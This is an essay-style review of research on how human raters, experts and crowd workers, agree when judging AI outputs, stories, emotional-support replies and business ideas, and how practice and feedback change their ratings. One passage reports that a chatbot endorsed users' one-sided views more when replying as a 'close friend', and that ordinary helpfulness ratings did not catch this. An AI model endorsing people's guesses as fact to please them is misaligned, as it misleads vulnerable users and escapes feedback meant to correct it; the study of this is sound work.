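The reply is weaker when the question has an answer that the designers do not know. If a chatbot recommends a dose of medicine, its answer may be dangerous even if every labeler and researcher likes it. Designers who simply want the dose to be right should hire people for their ability to judge doses, and a pharmacist who contradicts the answer key may be the best candidate. Coyne therefore recommends different procedures for different questions:

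| Question | Role for labelers |
|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension |
| Is the dose correct? | Evidence about facts |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views |
| Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election or decline to answer? | Authority |

This would cost more than a single procedure, and it leaves the difficult problem of deciding which judgment counts for more when an answer is accurate but offensive. Coyne acknowledges this and notes that current methods also weigh such qualities against each other, but implicitly.

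A single agreement rate for a whole dataset is hard to interpret. A rate of 73%, for example, might combine near-perfect agreement on facts with an even split on taste. The agreement on facts would be good news, and the split on taste might accurately reflect what people like.

### When a model supplies the answer key

Researchers can take the answer key from an existing dataset instead of writing it themselves. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested 90 annotators from Prolific with "golden questions", comparisons with a known answer hidden among ordinary ones. The known answer was the option that people had preferred in the dataset. To avoid doubtful cases, the researchers used only golden questions for which a reward model predicted that preference with more than 90% confidence. Each annotator completed nine comparisons, including two golden questions,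 and earned a bonus for answering both correctly.

Two questions are too few to judge one person. Someone who guesses would get both right a quarter of the time, and someone who agrees with the answer key on 90% of such questions would miss at least one 19% of the time. The bonus may still encourage people to take care, since they cannot tell which questions count.

Comparisons selected because the reward model is confident about them should often be easy, so a wrong label is more likely to reflect carelessness than a reasonable difference of opinion. But the model can also be confident because the labelers whose choices it was trained on shared a habit. If they nearly always chose the longer answer, the model would be most confident when one answer was much longer, and an annotator who preferred a short, correct answer would lose the bonus.

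## Stories and emotional support

There is often no right answer to whether a story is enjoyable or a reply is comforting, so these judgments can't always be checked against an answer key. In translation and summary evaluation, experts did best when they could point to a mistranslated word or a false claim. Ratings of stories and emotional support show how much of that advantage remains when there is usually no error to find.

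### English teachers and crowd workers on short stories

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared three English teachers with Mechanical Turk workers as raters of stories. The study used 200 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with one story opening by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The openings were at most 150 words long. Three raters scored each opening from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Each quality had a one-sentence definition, but no description of what a 3 or a 4 should mean.

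The teachers had degrees or certificates in teaching English to speakers of other languages, and each rated all 400 stories. The workers had to be in an English-speaking country and have an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. The researchers repeated the evaluation of the human-written stories on three days, with new workers each time. The table gives the alphas.

| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
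|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Teachers | Human | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Workers | GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.07 |

On the human stories, the teachers agreed with one another no more than the workers did on the first and third days, although they gave identical scores more often. All three teachers gave the same grammar score to 35.5% of the stories, compared with 15.5% for the first day's workers. But the teachers' grammar scores averaged 4.50, so most were probably 4s and 5s, and many would have matched by chance.

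The teachers agreed with one another clearly more than the crowd workers did only on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (0.54 against 0.10). They found relevance the easiest quality to judge in these stories, many of which soon strayed from the prompt. Relevance also comes closest of the four qualities to being checkable, because the prompt is on the screen. The teachers found coherence the hardest to judge. They did not know that a machine had written the stories, and spent time trying to work out what the author had meant.

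The size of that lead is uncertain. When Karpinska and colleagues repeated the study with three certified teachers from Upwork, alpha for relevance was 0.25 on GPT-2's stories and 0.49 on the human-written ones, whereas the first group had agreed more on GPT-2's stories. Still, both groups of teachers agreed more about relevance than about any other quality, for both kinds of story.

### Different workers on different days

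Like the 2020 translation systems, GPT-2 is now useful only for testing the raters. The table shows the average score for human stories minus the average for GPT-2's. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories from day 1 | 0.06 | 0.29* | 0.27* | −0.05 |
| Workers, human stories from day 2 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.27* | 0.31* |
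| Workers, human stories from day 3 | 0.04 | 0.23* | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | 0.01 | 0.44* | 0.79* | 0.49* |
| Teachers | −0.06 | 0.65* | 1.28* | 0.73* |

The first three rows use the same GPT-2 scores and differ only in which workers rated the human stories. A researcher who ran the study on the first day would have concluded that people wrote more coherent and relevant stories than GPT-2 but no more likable ones. On the second day, the researcher would have found the human stories more relevant and likable, but not significantly more coherent.

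These changes show how much the result depended on who accepted the work. They do not show that individual workers' ratings were unstable, because nobody took part on more than one day. Most workers rated one or two stories, while a very few rated more than half, so one careless worker could noticeably shift a day's average. The significance tests also treated the ratings as independent, which probably makes some of the differences look more certain than they are.

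Many workers were careless. Mechanical Turk recorded one worker as spending an average of 360 seconds on each story, but the real average, calculated from the times between submissions, was 22 seconds. Across the experiments, an average of 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds per story. Removing these workers' ratings from the second day's data raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38.

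### Both stories on the screen

Workers distinguished the two kinds of story much better when they saw them side by side. The gaps for coherence, relevance and likability grew to about two thirds of the teachers' gaps, mainly because workers gave GPT-2 lower scores. Like the teachers, they still rated the grammar of both kinds equally, so they were not marking GPT-2 down on everything. The *SummEval* workers' four scores, by contrast, seemed to follow one overall impression.

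The display helped workers see that GPT-2's stories were worse as a group, but it did not improve their agreement about which individual stories were good. Alpha for relevance was 0.20 on the human stories and 0.06 on GPT-2's, and the other values were all 0.13 or lower. The researchers calculated alpha separately for each kind of story, which leaves out any agreement that one kind is better than the other. The published averages and standard deviations imply that, with both kinds pooled, alpha for relevance would be about 0.21 for these workers and 0.50 for the teachers.

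The teachers also rated both kinds of story, all the human ones first and GPT-2's a week later, while the workers who rated single stories saw only one kind. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, more than most workers ever rated. Some of the teachers' advantage may therefore have come from seeing more stories rather than from their training.

*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reversed the order, with English teachers rating GPT-2's stories before the human ones, and gave three other teachers a random mixture of the two. The teachers again preferred the human stories, though not very clearly on grammar, so the order does not explain the preference. But like the earlier teachers, they saw both kinds of story. A fairer comparison with the crowd would use teachers who had seen only GPT-2's stories.

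Some of the teachers' disagreements arose because they applied different rules rather than because they made mistakes. Two teachers from Karpinska and colleagues' study met to rescore 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. In one case, one teacher had marked down slang as ungrammatical, while the other had accepted it because it suited the prompt. After discussion, they reached a consensus on about 80% of the stories and attributed the remaining disagreements to differences in strictness. The teachers suggested a standard rubric would have made the task much easier.

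### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

A study of emotional support provided a detailed rubric. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They then measured three things that a reply can do:

- **Soothe:** comfort the person, by recognising their feelings, calming them or affirming their worth.
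- **Reframe:** offer another way to see the situation, by suggesting a different explanation, explaining a psychological pattern or questioning where the person places the blame.
- **Endorse:** reinforce the person's view of events, by treating a guess about someone's motives as fact, agreeing about who is to blame or making the emotion more intense.

If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care, a single reply can comfort them ("That must have hurt"), suggest another explanation ("She may have had a difficult day"), and endorse their view of the friend ("She obviously doesn't respect you").

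Each of the three scores is the average of the ratings for three specific behaviours. The rater decides whether each behaviour is present and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 4. An absent behaviour counts as 0.

Two clinically trained experts from a university's professional counselling programme independently rated 60 replies. The lay raters were 94 American adults on Prolific. Each used a simplified version of the rubric to rate three replies to one post. Two AI models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, also rated the replies.

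| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Two AI models | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The figures for two lay raters are intraclass correlations, and the others are weighted kappas. With the weights used here, the two measures normally give almost the same value for the same scores, so the difference in measure cannot explain such large gaps between experts and lay raters.

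The experts agreed much more than the lay raters did about all three behaviours, so here experts still had higher agreement even though there were no errors to find. However, this result comes from a single pair of experts. The 95% confidence interval for their agreement on Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so they may have agreed on it hardly at all or nearly as well as on Reframe.

### What the lay raters missed

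Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters tend to overlook endorsement. The table shows how often a majority of the lay raters said a specific behaviour was present, for each verdict the experts gave.

| Behaviour | Both experts said present | Both experts said absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframe | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

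Lay raters missed 40% of the endorsements that both experts had marked. But the last column is almost the same for all three behaviours, which suggests that lay raters were about equally good at telling whether each behaviour was present. They were more willing to say that a reply was soothing than that it endorsed someone's view. If so, clearer instructions about what counts as endorsement might prevent many of the misses. The comparison leaves out cases on which the experts disagreed, and the 40% figure is based on only 30 instances.

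The lay raters' disagreement about endorsement also looks more like random error than a different standard. Their agreement was only 0.08, so with about three lay ratings per reply, their average would be expected to correlate with the experts' average at only about 0.34 even if everyone were judging the same thing. The actual correlation was 0.41. For Soothe and Reframe, the expected correlations were 0.68 and 0.65, but the actual ones were 0.53 and 0.51. Lay raters may have had a somewhat broader idea of soothing, which would fit how often they reported it when the experts did not.

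GPT-5.6 endorsed people's views more when told to reply as a close friend than as a therapist, but lay raters found the replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. General ratings of helpfulness would not reveal this difference, so training a chatbot on them would do little to discourage endorsement.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) also found that experts were more reliable than crowd workers when rating 200 conversations about personal problems. Under all four of the study's rating frameworks, language models were almost as reliable as the experts and more reliable than the crowd workers.

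### Business ideas from patents

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), experts judged business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. They scored the proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, the need for the product, market size and competitive advantage. Three experts worked in language technology research and had an average of 8.0 years of experience. Six worked in the IT industry and had an average of 5.7 years.

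Lin and colleagues tried to train a language model to imitate each expert. Fine-tuning, the best-known method they tried, reproduced the expert's exact score in 22% to 46% of cases, depending on the expert. Some experts were therefore easier to imitate than others, but these figures don't measure how much the experts disagreed with one another.

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, measured agreement directly in data from the same project. Their experts had each worked professionally in the field for at least five years. The table gives alphas for 12 experts in language technology and four in materials chemistry.

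| Quality | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Need | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Agreement was mostly close to zero or negative. The experts scored the other qualities only for ideas they had found specific enough, which removed some of the weakest ideas and probably lowered alpha.

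Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed more on which ideas were strong than on exact scores. They compared the sets of ideas that two experts had each scored above their own median, dividing the number of ideas in both sets by the number in at least one. But this measure does not correct for chance. Two random sets that each contain half the ideas would score about 0.33, so luck could explain most of the agreement in reported values such as 0.33, 0.42 and 0.43.

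Experts sometimes agree more than this about ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a panel compared AI-generated research ideas in pairs, and alpha was about 0.60 on all five dimensions. But raw agreement on overall quality was only 56.8%. The study counted a tie as half a vote for each side, and most disagreements probably involved a tie rather than opposite choices, which would explain how the two figures fit together.

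### Does training supply shared criteria?

One explanation for these results is that experts agree only when their training gives them shared criteria. Counsellors learn to recognise comforting language, for example, but may not learn a common test for when sympathy becomes endorsement. The experts' agreement on Soothe and Endorse fits this explanation.

Such training cannot be the whole explanation, because the lay raters did not have it and they also agreed least about endorsement. Part of the difficulty must therefore lie in the question. To recognise endorsement, a rater has to decide whether the reply presents a guess as fact, which may require judging what the writer of the post could have known. The rubric may have made this harder, because it gives a strength of 1 to a reply that repeats somebody's interpretation without endorsing it, although a reply with no endorsement should score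 0.

The ratings of business ideas are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Technical training should help most in judging technical validity, yet experts' agreement on it was below zero in both fields in the table. They agreed considerably more about innovativeness, which has no obvious professional test.

Psychiatrists are another counterexample. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health on eight aspects of safety and quality. They agreed little despite sharing a rubric, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where safety rules are clearer, and least about ADHD, where guidelines are less prescriptive.

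How much experts agree may depend more on the question they are asked than on their training. Chi and colleagues asked experts what a reply did, while Jafari and colleagues asked them how safe and good it was. Two clinicians can agree that a reply challenges a patient's beliefs but disagree about whether it should have. The two studies used different experts and replies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

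### Schools of thought

Another explanation for the psychiatrists' disagreement, from Jafari and colleagues, is that each had a coherent but different clinical philosophy. In interviews, one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. On this view, averaging their scores produces a compromise that none of them would defend.

The interviews make this plausible, but the ratings do not establish it. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, for a total of 1,080 sets of ratings, so the study cannot show whether any of them would have given the same scores again. Each philosophy was also represented by only one psychiatrist, so the study cannot separate the effect of the philosophy from that person's habits.

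Low or even negative alpha also doesn't prove that experts have opposing standards, because it can arise when they differ only in strictness. The psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Suppose two raters rank every reply identically, but one always scores it 1.69 points higher. If each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1, alpha is only 0.17, and if the standard deviation is 0.5, alpha is −0.48.

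The same problem affects the evidence that the business experts were internally consistent. Hirota and colleagues found that a language model predicted an expert's scores better when given examples of that expert's scoring than when given other experts'. This suggests that something about each expert was stable, but a model can predict a strict expert's scores better just by learning to give low scores, without learning what that expert values.

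Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25.0% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. Most of the scales had four levels, so random scores would match about 25% of the time and be within one point about 63% of the time. The experts therefore seem to have kept a rough opinion of each proposal but not a precise score. The paper does not give the number of cases, but the percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight.

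A better test would recruit several experts from each school, classify them before they saw any replies, and have them rate the same replies twice, months apart. The researchers would subtract each expert's average score to remove differences in strictness. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| Main cause of disagreement | Same expert, months apart | Experts from the same school | Experts from different schools |
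|---|---|---|---|
| Schools of thought | High agreement | High agreement | Low agreement |
| Personal standards | High agreement | Low agreement | Low agreement |
| Random error | Low agreement | Low agreement | Low agreement |

The researchers could also test whether the experts lack shared criteria by giving half of those in each school a precise written rule for the disputed quality, with examples. If the rule raised agreement between schools on new replies, the experts had probably lacked a common definition. They might still disagree about which replies were good, and a better definition would not settle that disagreement.

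## Raters before and after weeks of practice

Choices often become steadier with repetition. When people in experiments bid for the same thing in round after round, some of the inconsistencies in their early bids fade, and economists have two competing explanations for this. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Charles Plott proposed that people have definite preferences from the start but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. According to this discovered preference hypothesis, people make mistakes in their early choices and later choose what they wanted all along.

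Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, proposed the shaping hypothesis instead. People may begin with only a vague idea of what something is worth to them and drift toward the prices they see. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, gives a simple version:

new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)

Here θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.25, someone who asked for £1.00 and then saw a price of £0.60 would next ask for £0.90.

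Tufano tested the two hypotheses with a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade. Two hundred students were randomly assigned to 32 small markets. In each of six rounds, they stated how much money they would want for drinking 60 ml, and the middle bid in each market became its price. The drink has no shop price, and one student's dislike of it doesn't predict another's. If students were discovering their own preferences, average bids should have stayed similar across markets. If they were drifting toward their market's price, bids should have converged within each market while the averages of different markets moved apart.

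The results are consistent with shaping. Between the first and last rounds, variation within markets (measured as a sum of squares) fell from 127.8 to 59.9, while variation between markets rose from 26.3 to 78.3. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the total variation in the first round and 57% in the last.

Other experiments are less clear. The two in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies* gave little support to the idea that bids drift toward observed prices. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), 204 people repeatedly sold lotteries, and irrelevant price cues changed their asking prices. Further trading sometimes weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers conclude that people have underlying preferences of some kind, but that irrelevant cues can have a lasting influence on them.

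### Predictions for raters

Raters who practise alone can drift only toward the scores in the instructions and examples. If practice still makes them steadier, that favours discovery over conformity as the explanation. Raters who see each other's scores could become more alike for either reason.

Discovery and shaping can be told apart by which part of the variation in scores they change. Suppose 40% of the variation in new raters' scores comes from differences between items that all raters recognise, 20% from each rater's settled preferences and 40% from random error. Discovery might halve the random error, while shaping might replace half of each rater's personal preferences with ones the whole group shares.

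| Agreement between | Before practice | After discovery | After shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ratings by the same person, close together | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Two people in the same group | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two people in different groups | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Agreement within the group rises by the same amount in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. It is the only figure available for the *SummEval* experts, who saw each other's scores before revising their own. To tell the cases apart, researchers would also need a second group that practised separately, and repeated ratings early and late in the work.

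Seeing a colleague's score, unlike seeing a price for drinking vinegar, can also help a rater notice a real error, and this may have happened with the *SummEval* experts.

### Twenty-five annotators over four weeks

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people who labelled AI-generated dialogues in which one person tries to influence an adolescent. Ten were experts (five psychologists and five communication specialists), and the other 15 were five adolescents, five parents and five teachers. For each dialogue, the annotators chose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions, the adolescent's reactions and the possible consequences.

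The work had three stages:

1. **Before.** After training in the definitions, each person labelled 30 dialogues in a week.
2. **Main work.** Each person labelled another 174 or 175 dialogues over two weeks.
3. **After.** Each person labelled the original 30 dialogues again from scratch, in another week.

Between the first and second stages, the researchers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings, but they did not discuss particular dialogues. The procedure did not include showing annotators each other's labels, so this was close to independent practice.

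The researchers measured agreement with a version of alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of techniques.

| | Experts | Non-experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, before | 0.383 | 0.290 | 0.319 |
| Agreement between raters, after | 0.405 | 0.286 | 0.327 |
| Self-agreement, before compared with after | 0.514 | 0.394 | 0.442 |
| Techniques per dialogue, before | 2.06 | 2.68 | 2.43 |
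| Techniques per dialogue, after | 2.29 | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| Consequences per dialogue, before | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| Consequences per dialogue, after | 3.27 | 2.51 | 2.81 |

Practice barely changed agreement between raters. Overall agreement rose by 0.008, which was not statistically significant. Agreement between experts rose by about 0.02, which is also small and is based on only two experts per dialogue, one psychologist and one communication specialist.

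The difference in self-agreement between experts and non-experts is more convincing. It is about three times its standard error, judging by how much individuals varied, so it is unlikely to be chance. It may also explain most of the experts' higher agreement with each other. Dividing agreement between raters by self-agreement, as with the 2013 translation rankings, gives a rough estimate of how well their settled preferences match. Averaging the before and after figures gives 0.77 for experts and 0.73 for non-experts, so the experts' standards were only slightly more alike, but they applied them more consistently.

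These figures do not show whether practice made anyone's labels more stable, because a changed label could be a random slip or a result of learning. Experts may have changed fewer labels partly because they had less to learn. If everyone had also labeled some dialogues twice within the first stage and some twice within the last, the researchers could have compared early and late stability.

Annotators marked almost the same number of techniques in total (1,821 before and 1,816 after), but kept only 65% of their labels for the average technique. Some changes were systematic. Annotators kept about 75% of their labels for flattery and for showing disappointment, but only 41% for "Liking", which they replaced with "Labeling" in 15 cases. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that annotators had learned to replace broad, intuitive labels with more specific ones. That is plausible, but there was no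 answer key, so annotators may instead have come to prefer a different label.

### Faster and more confident

With practice, the annotators' average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Certainty rose in every group, but agreement among the non-experts did not. A rater's growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that other people would give the same label.

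On a separate questionnaire, the annotators reported that the second set was more demanding and that they had done worse on it. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a sign of learning, because people who know more about a task notice more of their own mistakes. Fatigue could also explain it, since the second set came at the end of four weeks' work.

The strongest sign that experts gained more from practice is that they listed about one more consequence per dialogue in their written answers afterward, while the non-experts' lists hardly grew. In all groups, later answers tended to be broader and more detailed. The longer lists are not necessarily more accurate, but random error would not explain why the experts' lists grew so much.

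### Whether the later labels were better

Markiewicz and colleagues also tested the labels by using them to teach AI models. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 some of the 150 repeated dialogues as examples, with either the earlier or the later labels, and asked it to label the dialogues from the main work. They scored it by the average overlap between the techniques it marked and those that at least three of the five annotators had marked.

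| Examples given to the model | Earlier labels | Later labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| 30 | 0.521 | 0.536 |

Without any examples, the model scored 0.383. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.268 after training on the earlier labels and 0.275 after training on the later ones. Markiewicz and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the labels improved.

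The same 25 people supplied the test labels, and they did so after the calibration session, which came between the earlier labels and the main work. This is a problem because the main labels and the test labels share anything the annotators took from that session, as well as any habits they formed during the main work.

Suppose annotators at first used "Liking" when a speaker praised someone's character, and later switched to "Labeling". A model trained on the later labels would outscore one trained on the earlier labels on a test that uses "Labeling", whether the switch was an improvement or a mistake. The test therefore measures conformity to the annotators' later conventions.

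The gain is also small and depends on how the researchers combined the labels. With 30 examples, the difference of 0.015 is about three times the variation between repeated runs, so it probably does not come from which examples the model saw. But every run used the same annotators, and another group might not produce the same gain. When the researchers required two annotators instead of three to mark a technique, the differences between earlier and later labels were no larger than the variation between runs.

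A fairer test would use labels from experts who had not taken part in the study or the calibration session. If models trained on the later labels matched those experts better than models trained on the earlier ones, the annotators would have moved toward a standard that other specialists recognise. The researchers could also train a model on some of the labels from each stage and test it on the rest from that stage. If the later labels were easier to predict, the annotators had probably become more systematic, though not necessarily more accurate.

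### Crowd workers over months

The non-experts in that study worked several hours a week for a month, much longer than most crowd workers spend on a task. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied people on Mechanical Turk who worked for up to nine months. None of the material was AI-generated. Workers described parts of photographs, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other workers' questions and answers were right.

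The researchers focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. Three other workers voted on whether each description or answer was correct, and a voter counted as accurate when they agreed with the majority.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

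Accuracy hardly changed, but workers got faster. Those who checked answers took 4.5 seconds per item at first and under 3.4 seconds by the end, about 25% less. The majority verdicts were a reasonable standard for this kind of material. They matched the researchers' verdicts on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000, and when new workers judged 15,000 items six months later, 99.3% of the majority verdicts were the same.

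A worker whose accuracy stays steady may still disagree with their own earlier ratings, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different items. Steady accuracy can also hide a decline in effort. About 7% of workers describing images resorted to phrases that were correct but would fit almost any picture.

People whose work deteriorates may also leave, which would make the average for those who remain look steady. In an experiment relevant to this, Hata and colleagues asked 1,134 workers to check image descriptions. Some had to get 96% of hidden test questions right and others only 70%. Half of each group could see their own rating and the pass mark.

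Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and the differences were not significant. Workers did not aim lower when the pass mark was low or try harder when it was high, but 200 of the 267 who could see the strict pass mark stopped working after their rating fell below it.

This is a weak test of the shaping hypothesis. Workers could see from their rating how well they had done, but it didn't show them anyone else's answers to imitate. The test questions were also deliberately obvious, such as whether a picture of a woman in a white dress shows "a very tall sailboat", so judgments had little room to drift.

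Workers differed in accuracy from the start, and those differences mostly lasted. For people who wrote questions and answers, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to perform at the group's average. Many workers improved briefly over the first few tasks, but practice alone did not make inaccurate workers accurate.

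Practice may help more when a task takes time to learn. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), crowd annotators judged AI-generated text, including summaries, and their project lead checked samples of the work. The quality of the summary judgments rose over successive rounds, which the researchers attribute to the annotators understanding the guidelines better. Quality was high throughout on conversational question answering, which the annotators had already practised. These checks measure conformity to the lead's reading of the guidelines. The lead also found lower quality in larger samples, so some of the changes may be due to sample size.

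Agreement can also fall during a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets, which were not AI-generated, as positive, negative or neutral. Kappa fell by more than 0.32 over eight batches. Two of the annotators increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as if they had stopped reading carefully.

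Timing predicted agreement better than anything else the researchers examined. Kappa was 0.98 when annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Annotators who labelled a tweet almost simultaneously may have been comparing answers, in which case their high agreement is weak evidence of independent judgment. They may also have been in similar states of attention because they were working through the same items at the same time.

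### Weekly feedback from an expert

Feedback gives raters an outside standard to learn from or imitate. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) studied two teams of professional annotators who looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes made by people, not AI. Two annotators labelled each meme separately, then agreed on a final set of labels with a third person, the consolidator. Each week, an expert in argumentation checked and corrected about 100 of these sets and met the team to discuss the errors.

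The table gives the range of kappas for the first team over the weeks of the project.

| Labels compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Individual annotators and the expert | 0.13–0.38 |
| Individual annotators and the team's agreed labels | 0.2–0.5 |
| The team's agreed labels and the expert | 0.46–0.61 |

Discussion brought the team's labels closer to the expert's. This is better evidence than a rise in agreement within the team would be, because the expert did not take part in the discussions. But the expert was checking labels the team had already agreed on. If those labels were visible, the expert may have accepted some they would not have chosen on their own, which would make the kappas in the last row too high.

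Bassi and colleagues found no significant correlation between annotators' weekly agreement with each other and their agreement with the expert. They conclude that agreement between annotators is not a reliable sign of correct labels. The conclusion is sound in principle, but this test is weak because, with about 13 weeks of data, a correlation would have to be around 0.55 to reach significance.

The expert found 2,001 errors in the agreed labels:

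- **Missed (1,102).** The expert saw a technique that the team had not marked.
- **Incorrect (706).** The team marked a technique that the expert considered absent.
- **Substituted (193).** The team and the expert marked the same words but named different techniques.

The first team made significantly fewer errors in later weeks than in the first week, when it had not yet received feedback. The difference was not significant in the second week. Feedback seemed to help most with incorrect labels. Sudden increases in these errors usually disappeared soon after the expert discussed them, whereas missed techniques remained common. An expert's explanation of why a phrase does not fit a definition does not ensure that annotators will notice the technique in the next meme.

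However, no team worked without feedback for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The quick recoveries are also weaker evidence than they appear, because an unusually bad week may be due to difficult memes or bad luck, and the next week will probably be better even if nobody intervenes.

The study also cannot show whether annotators learned to recognise the techniques or just adopted one expert's judgments, because the same expert gave the feedback and supplied the answer key. If that expert applied the label "loaded language" too broadly, annotators who did the same would appear to improve. Using two teams, each supervised by a different expert, would help to settle this. If the teams' labels grew more alike over the weeks, both were probably learning to recognise the same techniques. If each team moved toward its own expert and away from the other team, as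 the markets in Tufano's experiment moved apart, the feedback would be shaping their judgments.

### Training essay raters

Language examiners began studying the effects of rater training earlier, using student essays. *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters before and after training for an English placement test at UCLA. The raters scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language.

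Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards, the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity. Cushing Weigle concludes that training is better at making a rater's scores predictable than at getting different raters to give identical scores. For example, a rater may become less erratic but still score every essay two points higher than a colleague.

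Cushing Weigle measured consistency by how closely a rater's scores fit a statistical model's estimates of each essay's quality and each rater's severity. A rater with firm but unusual ideas about good writing would therefore count as inconsistent, even if they gave every essay the same score a second time. The improvement could mean that raters made fewer random errors, that they came to rank essays more alike, or both. Economists call these two possibilities discovery and shaping.

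Training can reduce differences in severity if it shows raters the expected score for each essay. For *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Attali (2016) recruited 48 Mechanical Turk workers with little or no grading experience. They scored 20 essays and, after each one, saw the score it should have received, based on the average from 16 experienced raters. The training took 32 minutes on average. Eighteen workers passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback.

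| Source of variation in scores | Newly trained workers | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 62% | 64% |
| Differences in raters' severity | 5% | 10% |
| Everything else | 34% | 27% |

The new raters differed less from one another in severity than the experienced raters did, but more in how they judged particular essays. Half an hour of feedback seems to have been enough to show them what a 3 or a 4 should look like, but their judgments of individual essays were less dependable. A typical new rater's scores correlated at 0.77 with the experienced group's average, compared with 0.88 for a typical experienced rater, though each experienced rater's own scores were part of that average.

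The new raters' scores also depended less on essay length than the experienced raters' did, so their agreement does not seem to come from rewarding longer essays. But Attali did not test the workers before training, and fewer than 40% passed. Some who passed may already have shared the experienced raters' standards, in which case the training identified them without changing how they judged.
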